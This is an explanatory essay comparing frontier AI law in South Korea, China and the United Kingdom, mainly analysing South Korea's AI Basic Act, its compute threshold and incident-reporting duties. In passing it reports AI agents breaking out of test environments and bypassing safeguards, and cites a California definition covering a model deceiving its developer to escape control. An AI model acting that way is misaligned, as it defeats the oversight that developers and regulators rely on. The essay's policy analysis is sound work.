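# Frontier AI legislation in South Korea, China and the United Kingdom compared

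## What separates a safety rule from industrial policy and content control

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. South Korea, China and the United Kingdom have taken different legal approaches to these models. South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since January 2026 and includes a safety duty for very large models. China has binding rules that apply before a service reaches the public, though most of them concern what content the service may produce. The United Kingdom has promised a law on the most powerful models since 2024 but has not introduced one. By December 2026 ministers wanted an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

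On paper, two of the three countries regulate AI and Britain does not. That comparison is less informative than it seems, because governments write AI laws for several purposes. Some provisions are industrial policy, which is mainly meant to build up a domestic industry. For example, amendments that took effect in South Korea on 21 July 2026 have public bodies give priority consideration to AI products and services, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Other provisions are content control, which is mainly meant to govern what a service may say or show. China's duty to label AI-generated material is a mild example, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes it as a main driver of stricter enforcement in 2026. Both kinds of rule can be reasonable, but a country could have many of each and still have no rule about a model that helps someone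 build a biological weapon.

### Law after disaster

The distinction matters because safety law has often arrived late. American officials in the 1930s already regarded the 1906 drug law as obsolete, but a bill to replace it stalled in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a history by the US drug regulator, the FDA. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a new antibacterial drug in liquid form as Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, and its laboratory had checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested drug was legal (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Inspectors could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. If the company had called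 it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it. President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, requiring manufacturers to prove a new drug safe before selling it.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that regulatory statutes follow crises and scandals. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) accepts that crises often spur regulation but gives exceptions. The US Acid Rain Program of 1990 came without a preceding crisis, and Hurricane Katrina perhaps changed little. So legislatures can act before a crisis, although they often don't.

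Whether legislatures should regulate AI before a disaster happens depends on how large and how reversible they expect the first one to be. About a hundred people died when the drug law failed, and Congress could then repair it. The case for early rules on frontier AI rests on the worry that the first severe harm could be far larger, or impossible to reverse. Someone who expects AI failures to stay small and correctable has much less reason to legislate before the evidence comes in.

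### Two tests of aim

Anticipatory safety regulation means binding rules that meet two tests. They target severe harm from a technology, and they are adopted before harm of that kind has occurred.

A rule meets the test of target if it names severe harm from the system itself. For frontier AI, the main harms of this kind are mass-casualty misuse, such as a model helping an attacker make a biological weapon, and loss of control, where operators cannot direct or stop an AI system. The harm has to appear in the text that creates the duties, or in a document to which that text gives force. The word "safety" in a title or preamble is not enough, since legislators also use it to cover fraud, discrimination, offensive speech and public order.

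The test of priority is whether lawmakers adopted the rule before such harm occurred. This can be hard to apply because the same law may come after one harm and before another. The 1938 Act came after the harm it addressed, but Ballentine credits it with preventing, some 25 years later, a US thalidomide disaster like those in Germany and England.

Small incidents are the hard cases for AI. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents resemble loss of control in kind but are far less severe. A law made in response to them would still pass the test of priority, though it would show less foresight than one made before they happened.

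Since one law can have several aims, both tests apply to individual provisions, not whole statutes. In a law that contains both a subsidy and a safety duty, only the duty counts as a safety rule.

A rule that acts before release can still be content control. China's generative AI registration requires a public service to pass testing and approval before launch, so it intervenes as early as the American drug law does, but it is content control if the examiners mainly look at what the service says. Conversely, a rule about labels can protect people from a dangerous product. The misbranding charge of 1937 helped inspectors and local officials recover more than 234 of the 240 gallons of elixir. That was lucky, and a labelling rule would be an unreliable way to catch the next poison, which might carry an accurate label.

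### Four tests of strength

A rule can have the right target and still do very little, so four further tests measure its strength: trigger, timing, powers and sanction. Besides the three countries, the European Union and some US states have frontier rules, and New York has begun registering the companies that its law will cover from 2027, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026).

The trigger is the fact that brings a model or a company under the rule. It may be the computation used in training, a capability that testers have measured, a use such as hiring or credit, or the system's audience. Chinese registration has an audience trigger. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the national internet regulator, ties the procedure to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. This trigger suits concerns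 about speech but fits severe risks poorly, because a company may run a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory, where it has no audience. A use trigger leaves a similar gap, because a general-purpose model may be dangerous before anyone has assigned it a use.

Timing is about when the duty applies, especially whether it applies before or after release. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because no one can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Even a duty that applies before release may come too late for some risks, since a system could cause harm while its developer is still working on it. The Commons committee counts weak controls on training and on internal use among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

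The state's two most important powers are access to a model, which lets officials or testers they appoint examine it without relying on the developer's own account, and the power to block or withdraw a model that fails. The EU's AI Act is a useful benchmark. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can request information, evaluate a model, and ask for remedies that include recall from the market (European Commission, 2025, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, tests models by agreement with their developers. The Commons committee points out that this cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

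Providers of general-purpose models that break the EU's rules can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the ceiling for any company with a turnover above €500 million. But an authority may choose not to use its power to fine. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that South Korea has put guidance ahead of punishment in the first year of its Act. That may be sensible for a new law, but it leaves the penalties' deterrent effect untested.

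### How lawmakers measure the size of a model

South Korea's safety duty for very large models, like the EU's, has a trigger based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), while a processor's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP over a week.

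For a standard language model, two numbers give a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values that make up the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the fragments of text the model processes in training, including repeats). The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as many operations, or four more, to work out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model GPT-3, uses this reasoning. It leaves out the attention operation, which typically takes less than 10% of the total compute for the models in question.

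*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) includes among its projections a model with one trillion parameters and 26.5 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹² × 26.5 × 10¹² = 1.59 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 16,000 A100 processors a year at full speed. Real training runs never reach full speed, and at the 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its examples, the job would need twice as many processors. Another of the Commission's examples, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

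The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that frontier training runs in 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that this figure grows roughly 3.5 times a year. At that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in under two years, so a threshold that only a few models cross when lawmakers adopt it will soon cover many more.

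The rules for counting compute can matter as much as the threshold. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token. For these models, *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters. One of its examples, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The active count gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. Using all 400 billion by mistake would give about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and place the model above it.

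Researchers and regulators also disagree about which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning uses little compute and developers repeat it many times. The European Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because the later stages use little compute but can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite.

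Compute is a crude measure, but Heim and Koessler give practical reasons for using it. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and a company that cuts compute to escape the rule will generally end up with a weaker model. They recommend it only as a first filter to alert the regulator to a model; closer evaluation can then determine which safeguards the model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar view that compute is easy to measure but less directly related to risk than a model's capabilities are.

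The objection has grown stronger since 2024. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that capability increasingly comes from computation at the time of use, when a model reasons at length or makes many attempts at a problem. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods heavily. None of the thresholds in Ansari's survey imposes a duty based on compute at the time of use. A compute trigger is still decent evidence that lawmakers had general capability in mind, but without an evaluation as well, it would miss some of the models that matter.

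### Layers of law

The rules in the three countries have different legal status, which affects their force and how easily officials can change them. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Decrees and departmental rules rank below statutes and are issued by a government or ministry. They also bind companies, but officials can amend them without a new vote in the legislature, so they suit details that go out of date quickly, such as a compute threshold. China's generative AI measures are departmental rules.

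A technical standard is a document in which experts specify how to do something, such as test a model or classify its risks. Standards are often not binding by themselves, but they gain force when a law or regulator relies on them. In the EU, for example, a company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. A government may address loss of control in a voluntary standard while attaching its penalties to a rule about content, and readers who see the two quoted together can mistake them for a binding safety law.

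Voluntary commitments include promises by companies and statements of principle by governments. In addition to its statute, South Korea has national AI ethics principles, which its government announced in August 2026 with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts said the principles read more like a declaration of values than enforceable rules (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). Such commitments can still change what companies do, and British testing of frontier models depends on them, but a company can withdraw from one without breaking the law.

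## South Korea's AI Basic Act: how it passed and what most of it does

South Korea's National Assembly worked on AI bills for more than four years before it passed one. The government put a general AI law on its agenda in 2019, and the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) had one of its agencies draft a text. Members of the 2020–2024 Assembly introduced eleven bills, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023, but it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes the bill's failure largely to a clause that would have made "allow first, regulate later" a general principle. Civic groups campaigned against the clause, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it.

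Nineteen new bills followed in the next Assembly. The law firm Shin & Kim counted five from the party then in government, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly. The science committee voted unanimously to merge them on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The merged bill left out the earlier allow-first clause and replaced the term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI".

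A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee still approved the AI bill on 17 December, after its chair argued that members should pass it now and amend it later to fix any gaps. On 26 December the full Assembly passed it by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, as The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reported. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026.

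Park attributes the wide agreement to the ministry's decision to put promotion and regulation into one package, which gave each camp something. Officials implied informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry, and that they included the duties on companies to win support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers. Park is a critic with a stake in the matter, having advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and later worked on the government's plan to amend the Act. But the explanation fits the Act as passed.

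The Act's purpose clause lists human rights and dignity, quality of life and national competitiveness, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The clause does not name any severe harm, so any anticipatory safety rule must come later in the Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT's statement on the day of the vote (2024) mentioned preventing risks in advance, but the minister mainly welcomed the Act as a step towards making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

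### Counting the articles

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists 46 articles in the amended Act. The table groups them as Park does, except that it splits Park's regulatory group into voluntary measures, duties and enforcement.

| Group | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions | 1–5 | 5 |
| Institutions and administration | 6–12, 39, 41, 42 | 10 |
| Promotion of AI and the AI industry | 13–26 (with 17-2, 22-2 and 22-3), 37, 38 | 19 |
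| Ethics and voluntary measures | 27–30 | 4 |
| Duties on companies | 31–36 | 6 |
| Investigations and administrative fines | 40, 43 | 2 |

On this count, 19 articles (41%) promote AI and 8 (17%) restrain it. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean lawmakers put the promotional share at 80–90%. The share reaches that range only if everything outside the last two rows counts as promotion, which gives 83%. The Act had 43 articles when it passed, and the three added since are all promotional.

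Counting articles is a crude measure, since one duty may matter more to a company than a dozen support schemes, but the Act's content points to the same conclusion. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes the Act as a mixture of a European model based on basic rights and an American one based on industry, with somewhat more weight on industry.

The promotional articles cover research money, training data, data centres, regional clusters, skilled workers and help with selling abroad. Small firms get priority. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, supports most of these measures but objects to the preference for small firms, arguing that competing globally takes scale. The report puts the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025.

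Article 6 requires a national plan every three years. The current plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), by the presidential council on AI strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회), covers 2026 to 2028. It again aims to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers and sets out twelve strategic areas, from computing infrastructure to culture and defence. One area is regulatory reform, but none has safety in its title.

Article 12, the main exception among the institutional articles, gives a statutory basis to the Korean AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, shortly before the Act passed. The institute analyses risks, develops methods for evaluating AI and works with foreign counterparts. Having a basis in law makes the institute harder for a later government to close quietly. Article 40 gives the power to investigate companies to the ministry, not the institute.

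### Labels, sensitive uses and foreign firms

Article 32 sets a safety duty for very large models. The Act's other duties on companies cover labelling, high-impact AI and representation in South Korea.

The Act's labelling requirements affect the most companies. Under Article 31, a company must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must mark generative output as such. Realistic synthetic sound, images and video need a notice that users can clearly recognise, though artistic works may carry it unobtrusively. Under the Act's enforcement decree, a logo on the screen is enough for output that stays inside a service. Output that users can download or share needs either a mark that people can perceive or a machine-readable mark plus at least one visible or audible notice.

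Like China's labelling duty, this is a mild form of content control. Its effect is also limited because the Act does not bind end users, who according to Park make most deepfakes. Lee gives the example of xAI's model Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would have required only a watermark on the results. A separate sexual violence law sets a heavier penalty of up to five years in prison for making such images with intent to distribute them.

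High-impact AI means a system that could significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and that someone uses in a listed field. There are ten fields, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, credit and the assessment of pupils, and the government can add more by decree. Three articles apply:

- Article 33 tells every AI company to check in advance whether its product is high-impact. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry.
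- Article 34 requires plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, as well as human oversight and records of the measures taken.
- Article 35 asks companies to "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's basic rights before they offer a product. No order or fine follows if they don't, but public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have had an assessment.

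Unlike the EU's law, the Act bans no uses of AI outright. It also applies much more narrowly than the list of fields suggests. For instance, the ministry's guidelines cover hiring only when it is fully automated. The decree exempts self-driving cars, nuclear facilities and digital medical products from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. The ministry has said that few current uses qualify, apart from highly automated cars, and that these rules are aimed at future risks.

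That makes these rules anticipatory in a loose sense, and a failure at a nuclear plant or a waterworks could certainly be severe. But they still fall short as rules for frontier AI, both in the risks they target and in when they apply. They address failures and unfairness in particular uses, and they do not cover a general-purpose model until someone uses it in a listed field.

Article 36 requires larger foreign companies with no address or office in South Korea to appoint a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, a company must do so if it meets any one of these conditions: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, a million daily users in South Korea, or an earlier fine for ignoring the ministry's orders. The requirement is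 useful because many of the most capable models come from abroad and a regulator needs someone to contact.

Article 4 exempts defence and national security from the Act and leaves the boundaries of the exemption to a presidential decree. The Judiciary Committee debated this two weeks after martial law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Kim Yong-min, an opposition member, said that leaving the definition to a decree could exclude almost anything, and asked whether the exemption would cover tracking lawmakers' locations, which had just happened. The minister replied that separate laws could deal with defence later. The exemption leaves a gap in the Act's coverage of severe risks, because failures of military systems could kill many people.

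### The amendments of 2026

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. On 30 December 2025, it merged nine revision bills into one, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). Some changes applied from January 2026 and the rest from 21 July. The details below come from the draft decree of May 2026, as summarised in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

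Public bodies now give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services, provided the products are confirmed to use AI. Under the draft, the statutory industry association confirms this, and the ministry can add further products by notice. The check does not cover safety, so companies can now benefit simply from selling AI, a much broader incentive than the one in Article 35, which rewards them for assessing their high-impact products.

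The amendments also protect "AI-vulnerable" groups, meaning people who have difficulty using AI products. Policymakers must let them take part and reflect their views, and the state may pay some or all of their costs. The draft includes disabled people, people aged 65 and over, job seekers, farmers, and employees of small firms outside the capital region. The provision is meant to keep people who can't afford powerful AI from falling behind. That is a sensible aim for social policy, but the danger it addresses is too little access to AI.

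Other changes let ministries draw on a state venture fund for AI start-ups and let universities and companies set up AI research institutes with public support.

### Objections from industry and civil society

ITIF argues that the definition of an "AI system" is so broad that it could cover statistical models in a spreadsheet. It would limit the term to machine-learning systems whose parameters are unknown to the provider or user. The criticism seems fair, but the broad wording matters less in practice than it might appear, because the heavier duties apply only to generative AI, high-impact AI and very large models. A maker of ordinary prediction software mostly just has to carry out the check under Article 33. ITIF also complains that the high-impact rules reward paperwork over measured performance. That criticism is harder to answer, since Article 34 does not set any result that a system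 must achieve.

CCIA, a US trade association for technology companies, focuses on who is responsible to whom under the Act. The Act puts developers and the businesses that build on their models into one category, "AI business operator". CCIA wants most duties to fall on the business that puts the system to use, because that business knows the context. This would suit CCIA's members, many of which are developers, but the Act's categories are confusing. Under the ministry's guidelines, a company that buys a hiring tool and uses it on applicants counts as a "user", whom the Act protects, rather than an operator.

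Civil society groups object to the same arrangement because it does little to protect the people affected by AI. Suppose a developer sells hiring software through a reseller to an employer, who uses it to reject an applicant. In the EU, the developer and the employer both have duties meant to protect the applicant. In South Korea, the developer and the reseller have duties towards the employer. Patients and railway passengers are in the same position as the applicant, since the hospital or the railway company is the user. Park finds only one provision that protects the people affected, the impact assessment in Article 35, which is also the one that companies can ignore without penalty.

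Lawyers' and digital rights groups have asked for bans on certain uses, as in the EU, and for protection of everyone a system affects. The Human Rights Commission has largely agreed. It opposed any delay to the Act in September 2025, and in December it told the ministry that the draft decree needed stronger protection for human dignity. Jang Yeo-kyung, head of the Institute for Digital Rights, argues in Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)* that people notice chatbots but often not the systems used in hiring, welfare and finance. If she is right, complaints will not reliably show how much harm AI systems do.

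MSIT has done most of what a ministry can do for industry without changing the statute. It describes its approach as minimum regulation and says the decree, written after public consultation, clarifies what the Act left open. It has also published guidelines, opened a help desk and held back most investigations and fines for at least the first year. But Lee cites a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups in which 98% did not feel ready to comply.

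Its response to civil society is weaker. One guideline recommends that companies consider affected people when they design user protection plans, but Park points out that this has no clear basis in the statute. The presidential council's response is more promising. Its plan instructs the ministry to amend the Act to protect "affected persons" instead of "users". The ministry has set up a task force, though Park doubted how much of the plan would reach the final bill. The critics are probably right about whom the Act should protect, and the council came close to conceding this with its instruction to the ministry.

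### One ministry, two jobs

MSIT drafts the national AI plan and runs many of the support schemes. It also decides what counts as high-impact AI, investigates companies, orders corrections and imposes fines. A ministry that will be judged on an industry's growth may go easy on it. The guidelines are some evidence of this, since the ministry used them to put most businesses that merely use AI outside the Act's scope without asking the Assembly to amend it.

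Park suspects almost the opposite motive, that MSIT wanted a law covering all sectors because it was competing with other ministries for control of a new technology. The part of MSIT in charge of AI descends from the old telecoms regulator, which extended its authority from the post to telephone networks and then to internet platforms. When a member of the Assembly proposed a three-year delay in 2025, the ministry held to the start date.

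These two accounts are compatible. A ministry that wants both wide jurisdiction and a thriving industry has reason to seek broad powers and use them lightly, which fairly describes the Act's first year. The arrangement can also be defended, because technical staff are scarce and a ministry that works with developers every day may understand their systems better than a new regulator would. ITIF would leave rules for medicine, finance and transport to the ministries that know those fields. That might work well for high-impact AI, but a general-purpose model belongs to no single field, so someone would still have to supervise it. If that remains MSIT, its conflict of interest will be greatest when the model is a Korean one it helped fund.

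## South Korea's safety duty for very large models

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires the developer of a very large model to manage the dangers of the model itself, however it is later used. The article covers high-performance AI, meaning systems that meet a training-compute threshold and two other criteria. The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life cycle. It must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT).

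The article leaves the detail to lower-ranking documents. The enforcement decree, which took effect on the same day as the Act, determines which systems the duty covers. The article's third paragraph leaves the methods to a ministerial notice, which will bind companies. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) reports that MSIT published two draft notices and five draft guidelines on 17 September 2025. The safety notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, sent the ministry its comments.

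Companies have had the final safety guidelines since 22 January 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* describes them as a reference document. So for at least the first seven months, companies had to meet the duty but did not have to follow the detailed instructions for carrying it out.

### What a developer has to do

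Under the guidelines, the developer first looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, according to Eichen's 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP. The developer draws on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then assesses each risk by criteria including severity, likelihood, frequency and manageability. The developer has to document these assessments and update them every quarter. Next it ranks the risks and chooses a countermeasure for each, with stricter internal approval for more serious risks. Finally it repeats the assessment to see whether the countermeasure worked. That last step means the procedure requires more than documentation, but Eichen mentions no level of risk at which a developer would have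 to withhold a model.

The developer needs a dedicated incident team, criteria for what counts as an incident, and monitoring for early warning signs. It must report an incident to MSIT within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days, and report the outcome within 15 days. The draft notice of August 2026 has the same three stages. The ministry's 2025 draft was looser, giving companies seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

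The 24-hour deadline is strict by international standards, as figures from BSA and 김 show:

| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| South Korea (draft notice) | 24 hours |
| New York (from 2027) | 72 hours |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU (high-risk systems) | 15 days, or 10 days for a possible death and 2 days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

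BSA wants a longer first deadline and no fixed date for the final report. Its case on the final report is stronger, because a company can tell the ministry within a day that something has gone wrong, but 15 days is not long to find the cause, measure the harm, remove the remaining risk and plan how to prevent a repeat. BSA also wants the clock to start only once a company has confirmed an incident. That would give companies more certainty, but it would also give them a reason to investigate slowly.

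### Which harms, and when

The draft notice defines risk as the likelihood that a system will harm people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, together with the severity of that harm. A safety incident occurs when such a risk becomes real or when something such as a system failure seriously endangers the public.

Article 32 passes the test of target, because the decree limits the duty to systems that could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and basic rights. It also passes the test of priority, because the Assembly adopted it before any AI system had caused harm on that scale. But the target is loosely defined, since basic rights in the South Korean constitution include equality, privacy, free expression, property and the choice of an occupation. Neither of the draft's definitions mentions loss of control or weapons capable of mass casualties. The guidelines list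 loss of control as an example of an incident, alongside illegal outputs and leaks of personal data, but companies aren't legally required to follow them.

California's definition of a critical incident is much more specific. According to BSA's summary, it covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to injury, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

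BSA, with good reason, wants South Korea to define incidents by concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. If every risk that becomes real counts as an incident, a company can cut its reporting by looking for fewer risks. However, BSA's wording would leave out near misses, such as an AI agent that escapes its developer's control but hurts no one. Such a case is probably the most useful warning a regulator could get, and California's fourth category shows that a law can include some of these cases without including every wrong answer from a chatbot.

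Article 32 does not require the state to approve a model before release. The life cycle includes development, so a developer should start assessing risks well before launch. But under the guidelines, the developer has three months to submit its documents after determining that a model qualifies, and one month to update them if a change increases the risk or a new risk is found. A company that decides on 1 March that its model qualifies could release it the next day and file at the end of May, by which time an open-weight model could not be recalled even if it was dangerous.

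A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research probably has no duty under Article 32 until it offers the model to others, because the Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI.

### Which models qualify

The decree sets three conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total to train it.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
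- It could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and basic rights.

So 10²⁶ FLOP is necessary but not sufficient for the duty to apply. The law firm Cooley, however, working from the draft decree, treats the compute figure as sufficient. Baker Botts took the 2025 drafts to include systems below the figure if they were "otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", an alternative that the final decree does not contain.

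The second and third conditions are harder to apply than the first. "Most advanced" is relative, so a model might qualify in 2026 and stop qualifying two years later because newer models had overtaken it, even though it was no safer. The third condition requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is before the duty to assess its dangers begins. The filing deadline is counted from when a model is found to qualify, so a company that decides its model poses no broad risk has nothing to file.

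The compute condition is a matter of arithmetic. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens just crosses the line:

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (17 × 10¹²) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens does not:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second model is well above the EU's threshold but reaches less than a fifth of South Korea's. A mixture-of-experts model can be very large and still fall short. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developer would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

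The draft notice counts all computation connected with training, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but lets companies leave out computation that made no material contribution to the model's performance, presumably including abandoned training runs. This is more lenient than the European Commission's method, which counts the computation used to generate synthetic data even if the developer discards the data. BSA complains, with some justice, that the draft does not define a material contribution.

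Because fine-tuning counts, one company can also push another's model over the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 16.5 trillion tokens, using 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second company then fine-tunes it on another 200 billion tokens, which adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.002 × 10²⁶. If this is a "substantial modification", which the draft also leaves undefined, and the model meets the other two conditions, the second company takes on every duty in Article 32, even for risks from a training process it never saw. The original developer has no duty under the article.

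BSA is right that this makes the company that knows least about the model responsible for assessing it. It proposes limiting the second company's duty to risks that its own changes create. But then nobody would have to assess the original model's risks, because its developer stayed below the threshold. A better rule would require the original developer to share its test results with anyone who modifies the model.

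### Does any real model qualify?

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. That is plausible for Korean models, since South Korea is still trying to catch up with the leading developers, but less plausible for foreign ones. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts frontier training runs in 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the threshold. Outside estimates like this can be badly wrong, but typical frontier runs would fall below the threshold only if this one were too high by a factor of three.

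The largest models of the leading American developers have therefore probably met the compute condition. They almost certainly meet the second condition, use of the most advanced technology, because they are the strongest models in the world. If the duty still applies to none of them, it must be because the government does not think they pose a broad and serious risk.

MSIT has since made that position hard to hold. In September 2026 it announced a working group of about 25 officials, company representatives and experts to help it write a national AI safety plan by December. *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that the risks of the most advanced AI were becoming real. Lee Jin-su, the official in charge of AI policy planning, said the country needed a stronger capacity to respond to them. If the ministry believes these risks are becoming real, it should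 say which models it has in mind and whether Article 32 covers them.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

ITIF regards the compute threshold, the labelling rules and the high-impact list as process-centred reporting duties, which in its view add administrative work without making companies more accountable. This criticism partly concerns what happens after a model exceeds the threshold. The threshold only selects models, so its usefulness depends on the quality of the assessments that follow and on whether the ministry reviews them critically.

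The compute threshold can include harmless models or miss dangerous ones. South Korea's second and third conditions address the first problem. For example, the duty would probably not apply to a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that only forecasts the weather. But because a system must meet all three conditions, the duty does not cover a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, however dangerous tests show it to be.

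This matters more as developers get better results from less training. In Ansari's illustration, a model that relies heavily on computation at the time of use would fall short of the South Korean threshold by a factor of a hundred. The EU's rules are less exposed to this problem because, as 김 notes, they also take account of a model's capabilities and reach.

The case for a compute threshold is largely practical. Heim and Koessler's reasons for using one all apply in South Korea, where compute is also the only one of the three conditions that a company can check without a lawyer. Most start-ups felt unprepared for the Act, but a start-up whose largest training run used 10²³ FLOP can be sure that Article 32 does not apply to it.

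Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. If they do, a high threshold covers the first dangerous model and gives the ministry some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. If a model trained with less compute can develop those abilities first, or within a few months of the largest models, the threshold offers little protection. The evidence that developers can substitute other methods for training compute is a reason to supplement the threshold rather than drop it.

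The threshold is also hard to keep up to date. The ministry would have to raise it to keep regulating only a few companies, because training runs are getting bigger, but lower it to keep covering the same dangers, because a given capability now takes less computation to reach. It would be better to keep 10²⁶ as a first filter and add a way to cover smaller models with alarming test results. The Korean AI Safety Institute, which already develops evaluation methods, could supply the evidence.

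### Orders first, fines later

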